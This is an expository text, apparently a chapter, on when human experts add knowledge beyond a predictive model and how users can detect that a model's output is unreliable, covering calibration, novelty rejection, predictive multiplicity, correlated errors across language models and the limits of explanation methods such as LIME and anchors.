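An organization can't find out whether its staff know something the model doesn't by checking who is more accurate, because a person can know more than a model and still predict worse. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with an outcome that is the sum of two quantities, *X* and *U*, plus some noise. An algorithm is given only *X* but uses it perfectly. An expert sees both quantities but takes in only whether each is positive or negative, and her predictions are inconsistent. The algorithm can easily be more accurate,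 yet her predictions contain information about *U* that no algorithm could extract from *X*.

Their test, ExpertTest, looks for this extra information directly. Let *Y* be the outcome, *Ŷ* the expert's prediction and *X* the model's inputs. If the expert knows nothing relevant beyond *X*, then among cases with the same *X* her predictions have no connection with the outcomes. Statisticians write this as *Y* ⊥ *Ŷ* | *X*. The test tries to refute it in four steps:

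1. Pair up cases whose inputs are identical, or as similar as possible.
2. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the expert's two predictions.
3. Count the errors in the resulting data, and repeat the swapping many times.
4. Compare these counts with the number of errors the expert really made.

If she used only *X*, the swaps should make no systematic difference. If her real predictions have fewer errors than almost all the shuffled versions, she must have been distinguishing cases that the model cannot.

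Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three emergency departments with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. Doctors had to decide whom to hospitalize. The Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard measure of risk, rates such patients from 0 to 23 using nine characteristics, including blood pressure, pulse and hemoglobin. Alur and colleagues counted hospitalization as correct if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to be readmitted within 30 days.

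| Rule | Patients hospitalized | Correct decisions | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' own decisions | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Hospitalize if the score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Hospitalize if the score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

A hospital that looked only at this table might use the score to decide whom to admit. With a cutoff of 1, it would send home more of the patients who didn't need a bed, but hardly any more of those who did.

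Alur and colleagues formed 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine characteristics. In most pairs, swapping the doctors' two decisions would not have changed how many were correct, because the patients had received the same decision or had the same outcome. In the other 44 pairs, the doctors had hospitalized one patient and discharged the other, and only one of the two turned out to need the hospital. The doctors had hospitalized the right patient in 42 of these pairs, so they must have used information beyond the nine characteristics. They may have considered whether the patient was taking blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely and which the score leaves out.

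The figure of 42 out of 44 may somewhat overstate how often the doctors were right. Patients must be in the hospital to receive an urgent procedure there, so admitting them may itself have made a "correct" outcome more likely. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not account for decisions that affect outcomes. They think the problem is smaller here because a specialist, not the emergency doctor, usually decides on the procedure, and because they could see which discharged patients came back.

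The test is also hard to use with many inputs, because few cases will match. An organization can instead pair cases that received the same model output, which shows whether its staff add anything to that model. Either way, a positive result shows only that the staff's decisions contain some useful knowledge, not when they should override the model. In this hospital system, it might also be a reason to add blood thinners to the score.

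### Radiologists with and without the patient's history

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that controlled what 227 radiologists knew when they assessed chest X-rays from 324 patients. The radiologists saw either the X-ray alone or the X-ray with an algorithm's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The algorithm had learned from more than 220,000 X-rays but was never given a clinical history, which contained the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

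A patient's history can matter a great deal when reading an X-ray. A cloudy patch may be fluid, pus or blood. If the patient has a persistent cough, it is probably pus from pneumonia, but without a cough, cancer becomes more likely.

Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists' probabilities with the combined opinion of five experienced specialists. Seeing the patient's history brought the radiologists 4.0 percent closer to that opinion on average. This improvement is small, and the figure may slightly overstate it because the specialists had seen the history too.

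The algorithm alone was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not significantly improve their performance on average. They did take the predictions into account, moving their own probability estimates 18 percent closer to the algorithm's. The predictions helped when the algorithm was confident that a condition was absent, or when the radiologist was unsure. They made assessments worse when the algorithm was unsure, or when the radiologist was already confident, and usually right, that nothing was wrong.

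Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a simple model of how people combine evidence:

log-odds reported = *b* × (weight of the algorithm's evidence) + *d* × (log-odds from the radiologist's own evidence)

An ideal reasoner has *b* = *d* = 1, and she counts only what the prediction adds to what she already knows. The radiologists gave the algorithm too little weight (*b* was smaller than *d*), but that alone would only have wasted some of the algorithm's value. The harm came from treating the prediction as independent of their own reading when both came from the same X-ray, which is the same double counting as in the fraud example. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that until someone can correct these errors, a hospital would do best to give most cases either to a radiologist alone or to the algorithm alone.

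People can have valuable information that the model lacks and still not benefit from seeing the model's output. A radiologist who reads the patient's history and then averages her estimate with the algorithm's may be less accurate than if she had not used the algorithm.

### When people override freely

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies judges who could override an algorithm that worked, unlike the broken tool used by hotline staff in Allegheny County. The algorithm, used in a large mid-Atlantic US city, estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again before trial, and recommends release or detention. The judge makes the final decision.

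To compare the judges with the algorithm, Angelova and colleagues needed to know how the detained defendants would have behaved if released, which nobody observes. Because the court assigns cases to judges almost at random, lenient judges release many defendants who resemble those stricter judges detain. The researchers used the behavior of these released defendants to help estimate how the detained ones would have behaved. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a judge did not look inaccurate merely because she preferred to release more people.

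On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

The more accurate judges and the less accurate ones overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper. Their difference in accuracy seems to come from how they used information the algorithm did not have. The less accurate judges gave too much weight to things like an out-of-state address. They also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing the case of someone else who had been arrested for a serious violent offense while on release, though that case gave them almost no information about the defendant in front of them. In a survey, the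 more accurate judges put more emphasis on mental health, drug use and money problems, and the less accurate ones put more on demographic factors such as race. Angelova and colleagues call this evidence about the judges' reasoning suggestive.

Business forecasting shows the same result less dramatically, but with far more data. Companies use software to predict how much of each product they will sell, and managers then adjust the predictions, often for a good reason, such as an upcoming sales promotion that is missing from the software's data. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies based in Britain, where managers adjusted an average of 75 percent of the forecasts.

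At three of the companies, the adjustments reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 points. Large changes tended to help, while small ones made little difference or did harm. Downward changes helped much more than upward ones, and more than a third of the upward changes were in the wrong direction. If these companies had allowed only downward changes, the error would have fallen by over 20 points. Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism among the managers and their colleagues in sales.

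At the fourth company, a retailer, managers' upward adjustments raised the error from 32 to 65 percent. Some of these apparent mistakes were not mistakes, because the software predicted likely sales while the managers estimated how much stock would prevent a shortage, which is deliberately higher.

*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that managers' adjustments to software forecasts typically improved accuracy for just over half of the products. It found little evidence that managers made good use of information the software lacked. Instead, they seemed to respond to irrelevant or weak cues.

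### Which overrides help

In these results, people did well when a specific source, such as a phone call, a medical history or a correct record, gave them relevant information that the model lacked or had wrong. Reinterpreting information the model had already used led to poor results. Fildes and Goodwin watched managers study the latest swings in a sales graph and come up with an explanation for each one, although many of the swings were random. The software's forecasts used the same sales figures and were not affected by these explanations.

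All the judges had extra information, but only a tenth used it well enough to beat the algorithm. To help, a fact must be strong evidence about the question being decided. An out-of-state address may seem decisive to a judge who is worried that a defendant will disappear, but it is a poor predictor. The only way to know is to check how people with out-of-state addresses have behaved in the past, and most decision makers never get that feedback. Judges don't learn what the people they detained would have done. Sales managers find out what sold, but none of the four companies kept useful records of why managers made each adjustment, so the managers couldn't learn which of their reasons were good.

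Making overrides harder may filter out weak reasons. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that large adjustments do better because making one takes courage, so managers do it only when they have reliable information. Requiring a supervisor's approval in Allegheny County may have had a similar effect, though nobody has tested this.

But personal risk can also discourage judges from making good overrides. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compares bail cases with and without a recommendation. Recommendations to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in borderline cases. The results fit the idea that a recommendation changes how much a judge risks by making a decision, perhaps because the judge can share the blame if it goes wrong. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a vote,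 judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants, with little change in defendants' misconduct.

### A face match in New York

In April 2025, New York police arrested a Brooklyn man named Trevis Williams on suspicion of exposing himself to a woman in a Manhattan building two months earlier. Facial recognition software had compared an image from surveillance video with police photographs and returned Williams as a possible match, according to a New York Times report that August. The woman then picked him out of a set of photographs. Williams spent more than two days in jail, and prosecutors dropped the case in July.

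The woman's identification partly repeated evidence the police already had, though it probably seemed like independent confirmation. The software had selected Williams because his face resembled the one in the video, and an innocent man chosen this way is much more likely than a random stranger to look familiar to a witness.

There was better evidence against the match. The woman had described a man about 5 feet 6 inches tall who weighed about 160 pounds. Williams was 6 feet 2 and weighed about 230. The software had compared faces, so his height was new information, and he could not have grown eight inches in two months. His phone's location data also put him about 12 miles away at the time, driving from Connecticut to Brooklyn. The police would have had to request that data, but they could have noticed the height difference just by comparing Williams with the description.

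## Signs that the model is unreliable in this case

The New York police could compare the face match with a witness's description. Often a user has no such outside evidence, but she may still be able to tell that the model is unreliable in her case. She can check how uncertain the model is, how unusual the case is, and whether other models give the same answer, all without knowing how the model reached its output. These checks mostly give her undercutting reasons.

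### Uncertainty estimates

Many models output a probability with each answer. These probabilities are *calibrated* if they match how often the model is right, so that about 90 percent of answers given with 90 percent confidence are correct. To check this, a developer takes cases with known outcomes, groups them by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The average gap, weighted by group size, is the *expected calibration error*. If it is large, the developer can use the known cases to adjust the raw scores so that they better match the model's accuracy. The user sees the adjusted percentage, or perhaps just a warning when it is low.

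Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions.

| Confidence | Answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 800 | 40 |
| 70% | 200 | 60 |

A user who checks only the 200 less confident answers will find 60 mistakes, three times as many as she would expect among 200 answers picked at random. The other 40 mistakes have a confidence of 95 percent, the same as 760 of the correct answers. A calibrated model has to make some mistakes like these, because if it were never wrong when 95 percent confident, it would be underconfident.

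Low confidence alone does not justify reversing a model's answer to a yes-or-no question, unless one kind of mistake is worse than the other. If the model is calibrated, the answer it gives is still at least 50 percent likely to be right. The confidence score is useful mainly for deciding in which cases to look for other evidence.

Calibration is also an average over many cases. The fraud classifier could be calibrated for applicants in general and still be badly overconfident about people who have just moved house. A model that reports 90 percent confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated if it is right 90 percent of the time, but its confidence can't help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones.

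A common way to estimate a language model's confidence is to ask it the same question many times and count how often the most frequent answer comes up. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analyzed 265,000 answers that 53 members of a graduate computer science class collected from three OpenAI models, asking a model each question 50 times. On a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, the largest model, GPT-4.1, gave the same answer at least 80 percent of the time in 77 percent of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48 percent of those cases. Its average agreement across repeated answers was 89 percent and its accuracy was 48 percent, which gives a calibration error of 0.41. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but slightly more accurate.

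Much stronger models have replaced GPT-4.1, which dates from 2025, so we can't infer today's error rates from the 48 percent figure. But however good a model is, asking it again can't expose a mistake it makes every time. Ding also found that some of the agreement came from the order of the options, which has nothing to do with the science.

### Unusual cases and changing conditions

A model's confidence can be least trustworthy on cases unlike anything in its training data. In many simple models, confidence grows with distance from the boundary between the model's two possible answers, so such a case may get a very confident output.

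Developers can add a *rejector*, a component that withholds the model's output and passes the case to a person. The study of this method is called learning to reject. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes *ambiguity rejection*, used when the model is uncertain, from *novelty rejection*, used when the training data lacks similar cases.

A simple novelty rejector treats each case as a list of numbers on comparable scales. It measures the new case's average distance *x* from the most similar training cases and converts it into a score such as 1/(1 + *x*). Suppose one loan applicant has an average distance of 0.25, which gives her a score of 0.8, and an 80-year-old who wants a first mortgage has an average distance of 4 and a score of 0.2. If the threshold is 0.3, the bank's system passes the 80-year-old's case to a loan officer. A higher threshold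 would catch more mistakes but leave the staff more cases to decide. For a related kind of rejector, Stradiotti and colleagues suggest setting the threshold according to how many cases people have time to review.

Developers can also compare whole groups of cases with the training data. If this month's applicants are much younger on average, the model may have become less reliable even if no single applicant stands out. Statisticians call a change like this *covariate shift*. A warning about it applies to the whole month, so it doesn't show which decisions are wrong.

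These comparisons use only the inputs that the model records, so Meehl's man with the broken leg would not stand out if the formula had no input for injuries. The relationship between the inputs and the outcome can also change while the inputs stay the same, which is called *concept drift*. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp imagine a model that estimates how employable job seekers are. If the government starts a program for people with certain skills, the model will underestimate their chances, even though their inputs match those of earlier job seekers. The agency using the model can notice this only by collecting recent outcomes, which may take a long time to arrive.

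Shortcuts also cause errors on inputs that resemble the training data. If every cat in the training photographs was sitting on grass, a model may learn to recognize the grass. It may then confidently label a dog on a lawn as a cat. Neither an uncertainty estimate nor a distance score would reveal the error, because the model is confident and the photograph closely resembles the training data.

Even without drift or shortcuts, most mistakes happen on cases that look familiar, because most cases do. Suppose 200 of 10,000 cases are outliers, and the model is wrong on 40 percent of those but only 9 percent of the rest. It makes 80 mistakes on outliers and 882 on other cases. A perfect outlier detector would flag only 8 percent of the mistakes, and most of the outputs it flagged would be correct.

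Such warnings may still be worth giving, because people seem bad at noticing the problem themselves. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp cite research by Chiang and Yin suggesting that laypeople who get no instructions rely on an algorithm more under covariate shift than otherwise. They also cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which warnings about unusual inputs improved people's decisions.

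### Equally good models that disagree

A bank can rarely identify one best model from its data. Developers choose a type of model and many settings, and they usually start the training from random numbers. Other choices would often have been just as defensible and produced a model that predicts about as well overall but treats some applicants differently, which is called *predictive multiplicity*. Statisticians call a collection of equally good models a *Rashomon set*, after the Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

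To measure multiplicity for one applicant, the bank repeats its whole selection process with different choices, runs each of the resulting models on her data and counts the decisions. Suppose that of 100 models, 62 reject her and 38 approve her. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that a split like this sets a minimum on the chance of error. Let *d*(*x*) be the decision that the true probability *p*(*x*) warrants, and *d̂*(*x*) the decision of a model drawn at random from the process, with 1 for approval and 0 for rejection. Then

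*P*(*d̂*(*x*) ≠ *d*(*x*)) ≥ min{*P*(*d̂*(*x*) = 1), *P*(*d̂*(*x*) = 0)}

If the applicant's data warrant approval, the 62 models that reject her are wrong, and if they warrant rejection, the 38 that approve her are wrong. Nobody knows which decision the data warrant, but either way a model drawn at random has at least a 38 percent chance of being wrong.

The theorem assumes that the bank's own model is a random draw from the same process, and that the bank has no good reason to think it better than the others. It also assumes that the applicant's recorded data are correct, and that the bank chose the 100 models at random, without regard to her data. If it considered her data, it could pick models that happen to agree about her.

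With few models, the estimate tends to be too low. If the process approves an applicant exactly half the time, the true bound is 50 percent. Two models drawn at random agree half the time, giving an estimate of zero, and disagree the other half, giving an estimate of 50 percent, so the average estimate is only 25 percent.

The 38 percent is a chance of error before anyone knows which way the bank's model decided, so an applicant who already knows that the bank rejected her can't take it as the chance that her rejection was wrong. All 62 rejecting models are correct if her data warrant rejection and wrong if her data warrant approval, and the split doesn't show how probable each possibility is. The bank could learn more by lending to some applicants with similar splits and seeing how many repay.

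The bound can never exceed 50 percent, so it can't show by itself that a decision is probably wrong. If all 100 models agree, the bound is zero, but the decision could still be wrong because the models all learned from the same data and may have the same gaps.

It also matters why the models disagree. If the threshold is 0.8 and all the estimates lie between 0.79 and 0.81, the models largely agree about the applicant. A wrong decision then costs the bank little on average, because its expected return is almost the same whether it lends to her or turns her down. If the estimates range from 0.4 to 0.95, her data leave it unclear how likely she is to repay, and a payslip or a reference could be very valuable. The bank should therefore report the spread of the estimates as well as the count.

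### Asking another model

Users of commercial language models can't retrain them, but they can ask another company's model the same question. If the two models disagree, at least one of them is wrong, and the user knows to look further. It is harder to say how much the user learns if they agree.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often two models are both wrong. They apply it to false claims that both models accept, but it holds for mistakes on any set of yes-or-no questions. If the models' error rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂ and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, then

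*P*(both wrong) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Suppose the model that makes the recommendation is wrong 10 percent of the time and the model that checks it is wrong 5 percent of the time.

| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.3 | All the checker's errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models wrong | 0.5% | 2.5% | 5% |
| Chance of error when they agree | 0.6% | 2.7% | 5.3% |
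| Recommender's mistakes that the checker exposes | 95% | 75% | 50% |

When the errors are independent, agreement cuts the chance of a mistake from 10 percent to 0.6 percent. With a correlation of 0.3, the risk is more than four times as large. In the last column, an answer both agree on is slightly more likely to be wrong than the checker's answer alone, because the recommender catches none of the checker's mistakes.

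Language models' errors are strongly correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company tended to share more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent.

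Adding more models helps less than one might expect. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people and found an average correlation of 0.39 between the models' errors. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

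9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, compared with the 99.99 percent expected if they had been independent. Unanimity was still good evidence, since the panel's majority was right on only 72 percent of all the questions. Some of the "errors" are debatable, because Kohli deliberately included many questions on which people disagree.

Even the correlations between pairs of models can understate how often a large group fails together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on the same 5.2 percent of the problems, more than twice the 2.3 percent that Chen's statistical model predicted from the pairwise correlations. That is only 17 problems, however, and a mistake in the answer key would also make every model look wrong.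 Even when all the models fail on an open-ended problem, their wrong answers may differ, which would still warn a user who compared them.

Gorbett and colleagues found little benefit in a common precaution, choosing a checker from another company. They tested 15 models on true and false claims, using small classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activity whether it treats a claim as true. Errors were less correlated between models from different families (0.26) than between models from the same family (0.36), but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type of classifier, it rose slightly. That share varied much more between individual pairs, from 0.5 to 29 percent. A user would probably do better to pick the most accurate checker she can find.

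A checker that uses different evidence is more promising. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp give the example of a model that uses the images in a video clip to label the animal, and a separate system that detects barking in the audio. Barking is a rebutting reason against the label "cat", and whatever made the image misleading is unlikely to have affected the sound.

Users can also catch some shared mistakes by asking two models about opposite claims. Gorbett and colleagues give the example of "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error, and a user can see this without knowing any arithmetic. Suppose that in 100 such pairs, both models accept the false claim 10 times, and in six of those they also both accept the true one. The test catches those six mistakes but misses the other four, where at least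 one model rejects the true claim and so gives consistent answers.

### How people respond to the warnings

A warning that the model may be wrong helps only if someone can do better than the model on the flagged cases. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini with more than 420 members of the public on questions that ranged from graduate science to spotting deception. The model was right 68.9 percent of the time, and the participants' majority answer was right 49.9 percent of the time. Switching to the participants' answer whenever the model's calibrated confidence was low and theirs was high raised accuracy to only 69.3 percent, a gain too small for the study to detect reliably.

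The model was wrong and the participants right on only 8.9 percent of the questions, so there was little to gain. The model's confidence was also bad at identifying those questions. On the deception tasks, its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

Xu and colleagues also showed participants the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, for questions on which the model had low confidence. Participants' accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, about the same as the model's own 37.7 percent. Most of the improvement came on questions the model had answered correctly, where participants gained 17.4 percentage points. They gained 5.3 points on questions it had answered incorrectly, which could be chance. Experts might have caught more mistakes.

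*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier experiments with similar results. In one, users struggled with the same cases where the AI had low confidence, so their decisions did not improve. In another, hedged wording made users accept fewer answers but did not make them more accurate.

People respond to a model's confidence, though perhaps only slightly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants were more confident in their decisions when the AI's certainty was high, but only by 0.2 to 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. Their confidence in their own answer may matter more, though relying on it is a good policy only for people who know when they are right. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that participants adopted the AI's answer 82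 percent of the time when they were least sure of their own and 36 percent when they were most sure.

Disagreement between models has a stronger effect. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, asked 348 people to predict a person's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. After a first guess, participants saw advice from one, three or five models. The models came from a Rashomon set and were each exactly 70 percent accurate, so when they disagreed, participants saw predictive multiplicity directly.

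Three models led to better decisions than one on the income and dating tasks, and five gave no clear improvement over one. The results for panels of three show what a single dissenting model does:

| Participants who first disagreed with the panel's majority | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept a correct answer, panel unanimous | 21% | 42% | 32% |
| Kept a correct answer, one model dissenting | 60% | 75% | 65% |
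| Switched to the correct answer, panel unanimous | 90% | 54% | 59% |
| Switched to the correct answer, one model dissenting | 46% | 31% | 37% |

A dissenting model made people much less likely to follow the majority, whether it was right or wrong, which reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance. A general warning to be suspicious would have done the same. Some of this doubt is reasonable, because a divided panel deserves less trust than a unanimous one. But participants had only the profile that the models had used, so the dissent gave them a reason to doubt the majority without any new evidence about who was right. When panels of five split three to two, their advice did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the tasks.

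## What an explanation of the model can show about a single decision

A user can run all of these checks without knowing how the model reached its output. Model explanations are supposed to supply that knowledge, usually in the hope that users will spot a mistake when the model's reasoning conflicts with something they know. For example, an applicant who learns that a bank's model favors people who ask for larger loans may well conclude that it has misjudged her.

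Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, call intuition the "unacknowledged bridge" between describing a model and judging whether its decisions are justified. They doubt that intuition is good enough to support that judgment, because people value machine learning partly for finding statistical relationships that defy intuition. A relationship that surprises the user may be an error in the model or a real pattern the user didn't know about.

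Freiesleben and colleagues set this doubt aside and assume that the user's intuition is correct. They pair each of three kinds of explanation with a common intuition, and prove that a conflict between the two shows an error within some chosen distance of the applicant's data. The error may be in a decision about someone else, or only in the model's estimates.

They use one artificial model to show that the decision about a particular applicant can still be right. In loan terms, each applicant has a score between 0 and 1, which is also her true probability of repaying, and the bank should lend to anyone above 0.5. For scores up to 0.5, the model's estimate is twice the score. Above that, the estimate falls steadily, reaching zero at a score of 1. With the same 0.5 cutoff, the model approves everyone who scores between 0.25 and 0.75.

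| Score (true probability) | Model's estimate | Model's decision | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.40 | Reject | Reject |
| 0.26 | 0.52 | Approve | Reject |
| 0.49 | 0.98 | Approve | Reject |
| 0.55 | 0.90 | Approve | Approve |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | Approve | Approve |

### Counterfactuals and similar cases

A counterfactual tool searches for the smallest change to the input that reverses the decision. Checking every possible input takes too long for most models, so tools usually return a small change that may not be the smallest.

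Freiesleben and colleagues tried this on a standard set of 1,000 German credit records. They trained a decision tree, a model that sorts cases by applying a series of tests to their features. For each rejected applicant, they changed one feature at a time, trying every value that occurred in the data. One applicant had asked for a loan of 1,344, and the tree would have approved her if she had asked for 1,382.

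She could object that two people who differ so little deserve the same decision. If she is right, the model must have decided one of the two cases wrongly, because it treats them differently. But this doesn't show which case it got wrong. In the artificial example, the model rejects an applicant with a score of 0.20 and approves the counterfactual applicant, who has a score of 0.26. It should have rejected both, so if the bank corrected the mistake, the first applicant would still have no loan.

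The intuition is also unreliable near a threshold. Freiesleben and colleagues mention two similar applicants aged 17 and 18, only one of whom is old enough to sign for a loan. Even a perfect model would approve someone whose probability was just above 0.5 and reject someone just below it. If every such pair had to receive the same decision, a chain of small steps would connect all the applicants, and the bank would have to approve everyone or no one. A close counterfactual may therefore mean only that the applicant was near the threshold.

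### LIME and the direction of a feature

LIME approximates the model near one case with a simple linear equation:

1. It generates many artificial cases by randomly varying the applicant's data.
2. It runs the model on each of them.
3. It fits an equation *g*(*x*) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … to the model's outputs.
4. It reports the weights *w*, which show how strongly each feature pushes the output up or down near this case.

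For the German applicant, LIME gave the requested amount a positive weight of 0.0614. This means that in cases similar to hers, asking for more money made approval more likely, which agrees with the counterfactual.

This conflicts with the intuition that a feature should push in one direction only. Suppose that the true probability of repayment never falls when income rises, but LIME gives income a negative weight *w*. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that some of the model's estimates nearby must be wrong, provided that LIME varied the features independently and that

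average of (*g*(*x*) − *p̂*(*x*))² < variance of *w* × income

The left-hand side measures how badly LIME's equation fits the model. The condition is needed because an equation that fits badly can slope down even though the model's estimates slope up. If all the estimates were correct, they would never fall as income rose. Estimates that never fall come closest to a falling line when they are flat, and even then the gap is at least as large as the right-hand side. A smaller gap means the estimates fall somewhere.

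This conclusion is weaker than the one about counterfactuals because it concerns only estimates. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and two applicants differ only in income. If the model gives the richer one a 0.30 chance of repaying and the poorer one 0.32, at least one estimate is wrong, but both are far below the threshold, so both rejections may be right. In the artificial example, LIME fits the model perfectly around a score of 0.60 and finds a slope of −2 when the true slope is +1, but every decision between 0.5 and 0.7 is still correct.

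The intuition has exceptions here too. Freiesleben and colleagues suggest that very high incomes may go with irregular self-employment, so a higher income could occasionally be a bad sign.

### Anchors and sufficient reasons

An *anchor* is a set of conditions that the applicant meets and that almost always lead the model to the same decision. To find one, a tool typically starts with no conditions and adds them one by one. After each addition, it samples nearby cases that meet the conditions and measures the share that receive the applicant's decision. This share is the anchor's *precision*, and the tool stops when the precision is high enough.

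In a small decision tree, the questions that led to a decision give the anchor directly. Freiesleben and colleagues used such a tree to explain the decision on another rejected applicant in the German data. The tree rejected anyone with a low code for checking account status who wanted a loan for more than 31.5 months, a rule that covered 83 people in the training data. They compared this with a rule that applicants who want long loans but have a high enough savings code should be approved. Ten of the 83 met the conditions of both rules, so if the second rule is right, the tree is wrong about those ten. The rejected applicant was a good credit risk, but the anchor did not show this.

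The theorem generalizes this. Suppose an anchor for rejection has a precision of 95 percent, and some other set of conditions really is sufficient for approval. If the model made no wrong decisions nearby, it would approve every case that met both sets of conditions, so these cases could make up at most 5 percent of the cases the anchor covers. If more than 5 percent of all nearby cases meet both, the model must have wrongly rejected some of them.

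In the artificial example, the applicant has a score of 0.55 and the model rightly approves her. The anchor is "between 0.25 and 0.75", with a precision of 100 percent, and it conflicts with the correct rule that a score below 0.5 is enough for rejection. Someone with 0.49 meets both conditions, and the model wrongly approves him. But that rule doesn't apply to the applicant. If a correct rule did apply to her and the model decided against it, she could show that the decision was wrong from the rule and the decision alone, without the anchor.

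### What a nearby error is worth

Freiesleben and colleagues consider a nearby error a very weak ground for overturning a decision, because most models make errors somewhere. Their tree for the first German applicant classified about 68 percent of the test cases correctly, while approving everyone would have been correct in about 70 percent.

The theorems rule out a proof that the decision is wrong, but a clash could still be evidence of an error. Suppose clashes turn up near 60 percent of wrong decisions and 40 percent of right ones. The likelihood ratio would then be 1.5, so finding a clash would raise a 10 percent chance of error to about 14 percent. That might justify reviewing the decision but not overriding it. The real ratio would depend on the model, and a bank could measure it only by collecting explanations for decisions whose outcomes it knows.

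Explanations may reveal little even about nearby cases. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) starts with all the models a user considers possible after seeing an output. An explanation may rule out some of these, but it counts as *informative* only if the remaining models allow fewer patterns of predictions on other cases. If the model could be any smooth function, learning its slope at one point is not informative, because the function could bend right next to that point. The paper proves a similar result for SHAP when the model could be a decision tree of any size.

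Both methods are informative when the user knows the model is simple enough, as with a decision tree with only a few questions. So a bank could make its explanations more useful by also guaranteeing that its estimates change gradually. But the models people most want explained are usually complicated.

### Why explanations need background knowledge

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, give a more general argument. They distinguish three things that an explanation might help a person understand better. The *task decision boundary* separates cases where the correct answer is yes from cases where it is no. The *model decision boundary* separates cases where the model's answer is yes from cases where it is no. *Model error* is the region between the two boundaries, where the model's answer is wrong.

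They draw a causal diagram of how these are connected for a single case:

| Quantity | What determines it |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | The case and the task |
| Model's output | The case and the model |
| Error | Whether the output differs from the correct answer |
| Explanation | The case and the model |

The task affects the explanation only through the case and the model. Once the case and model are fixed, the explanation is statistically independent of the correct answer, and therefore of whether the output is wrong. Chen and colleagues conclude that when people can already see the output, an explanation cannot help them better understand the task or the model's errors unless they already know something about the task. Without such knowledge, their best policy is to follow the model. An explanation can still help people predict the output when it is hidden.

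Their example is an alien who knows no human language and has to sort news articles by topic. An explanation highlights the word "basketball" in an article that the model labeled as sports. The alien learns that the model connects this string of symbols with sports, but can't tell whether it should.

The proof assumes that the output is the best answer the model could have given. If the model contained more information about the correct answer, an explanation might reveal it. The assumption is reasonable for a simple loan model, but experiments on the internal computation of some language models show that it fails for them.

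Chen and colleagues describe two ways in which a person's knowledge can make an explanation useful. She may know that a feature is irrelevant to the question, or that the model has connected it with the answer in the wrong way, for example by treating education as a sign that a defendant will reoffend. The explanation may prompt her to use this knowledge when she otherwise would have had no occasion to.

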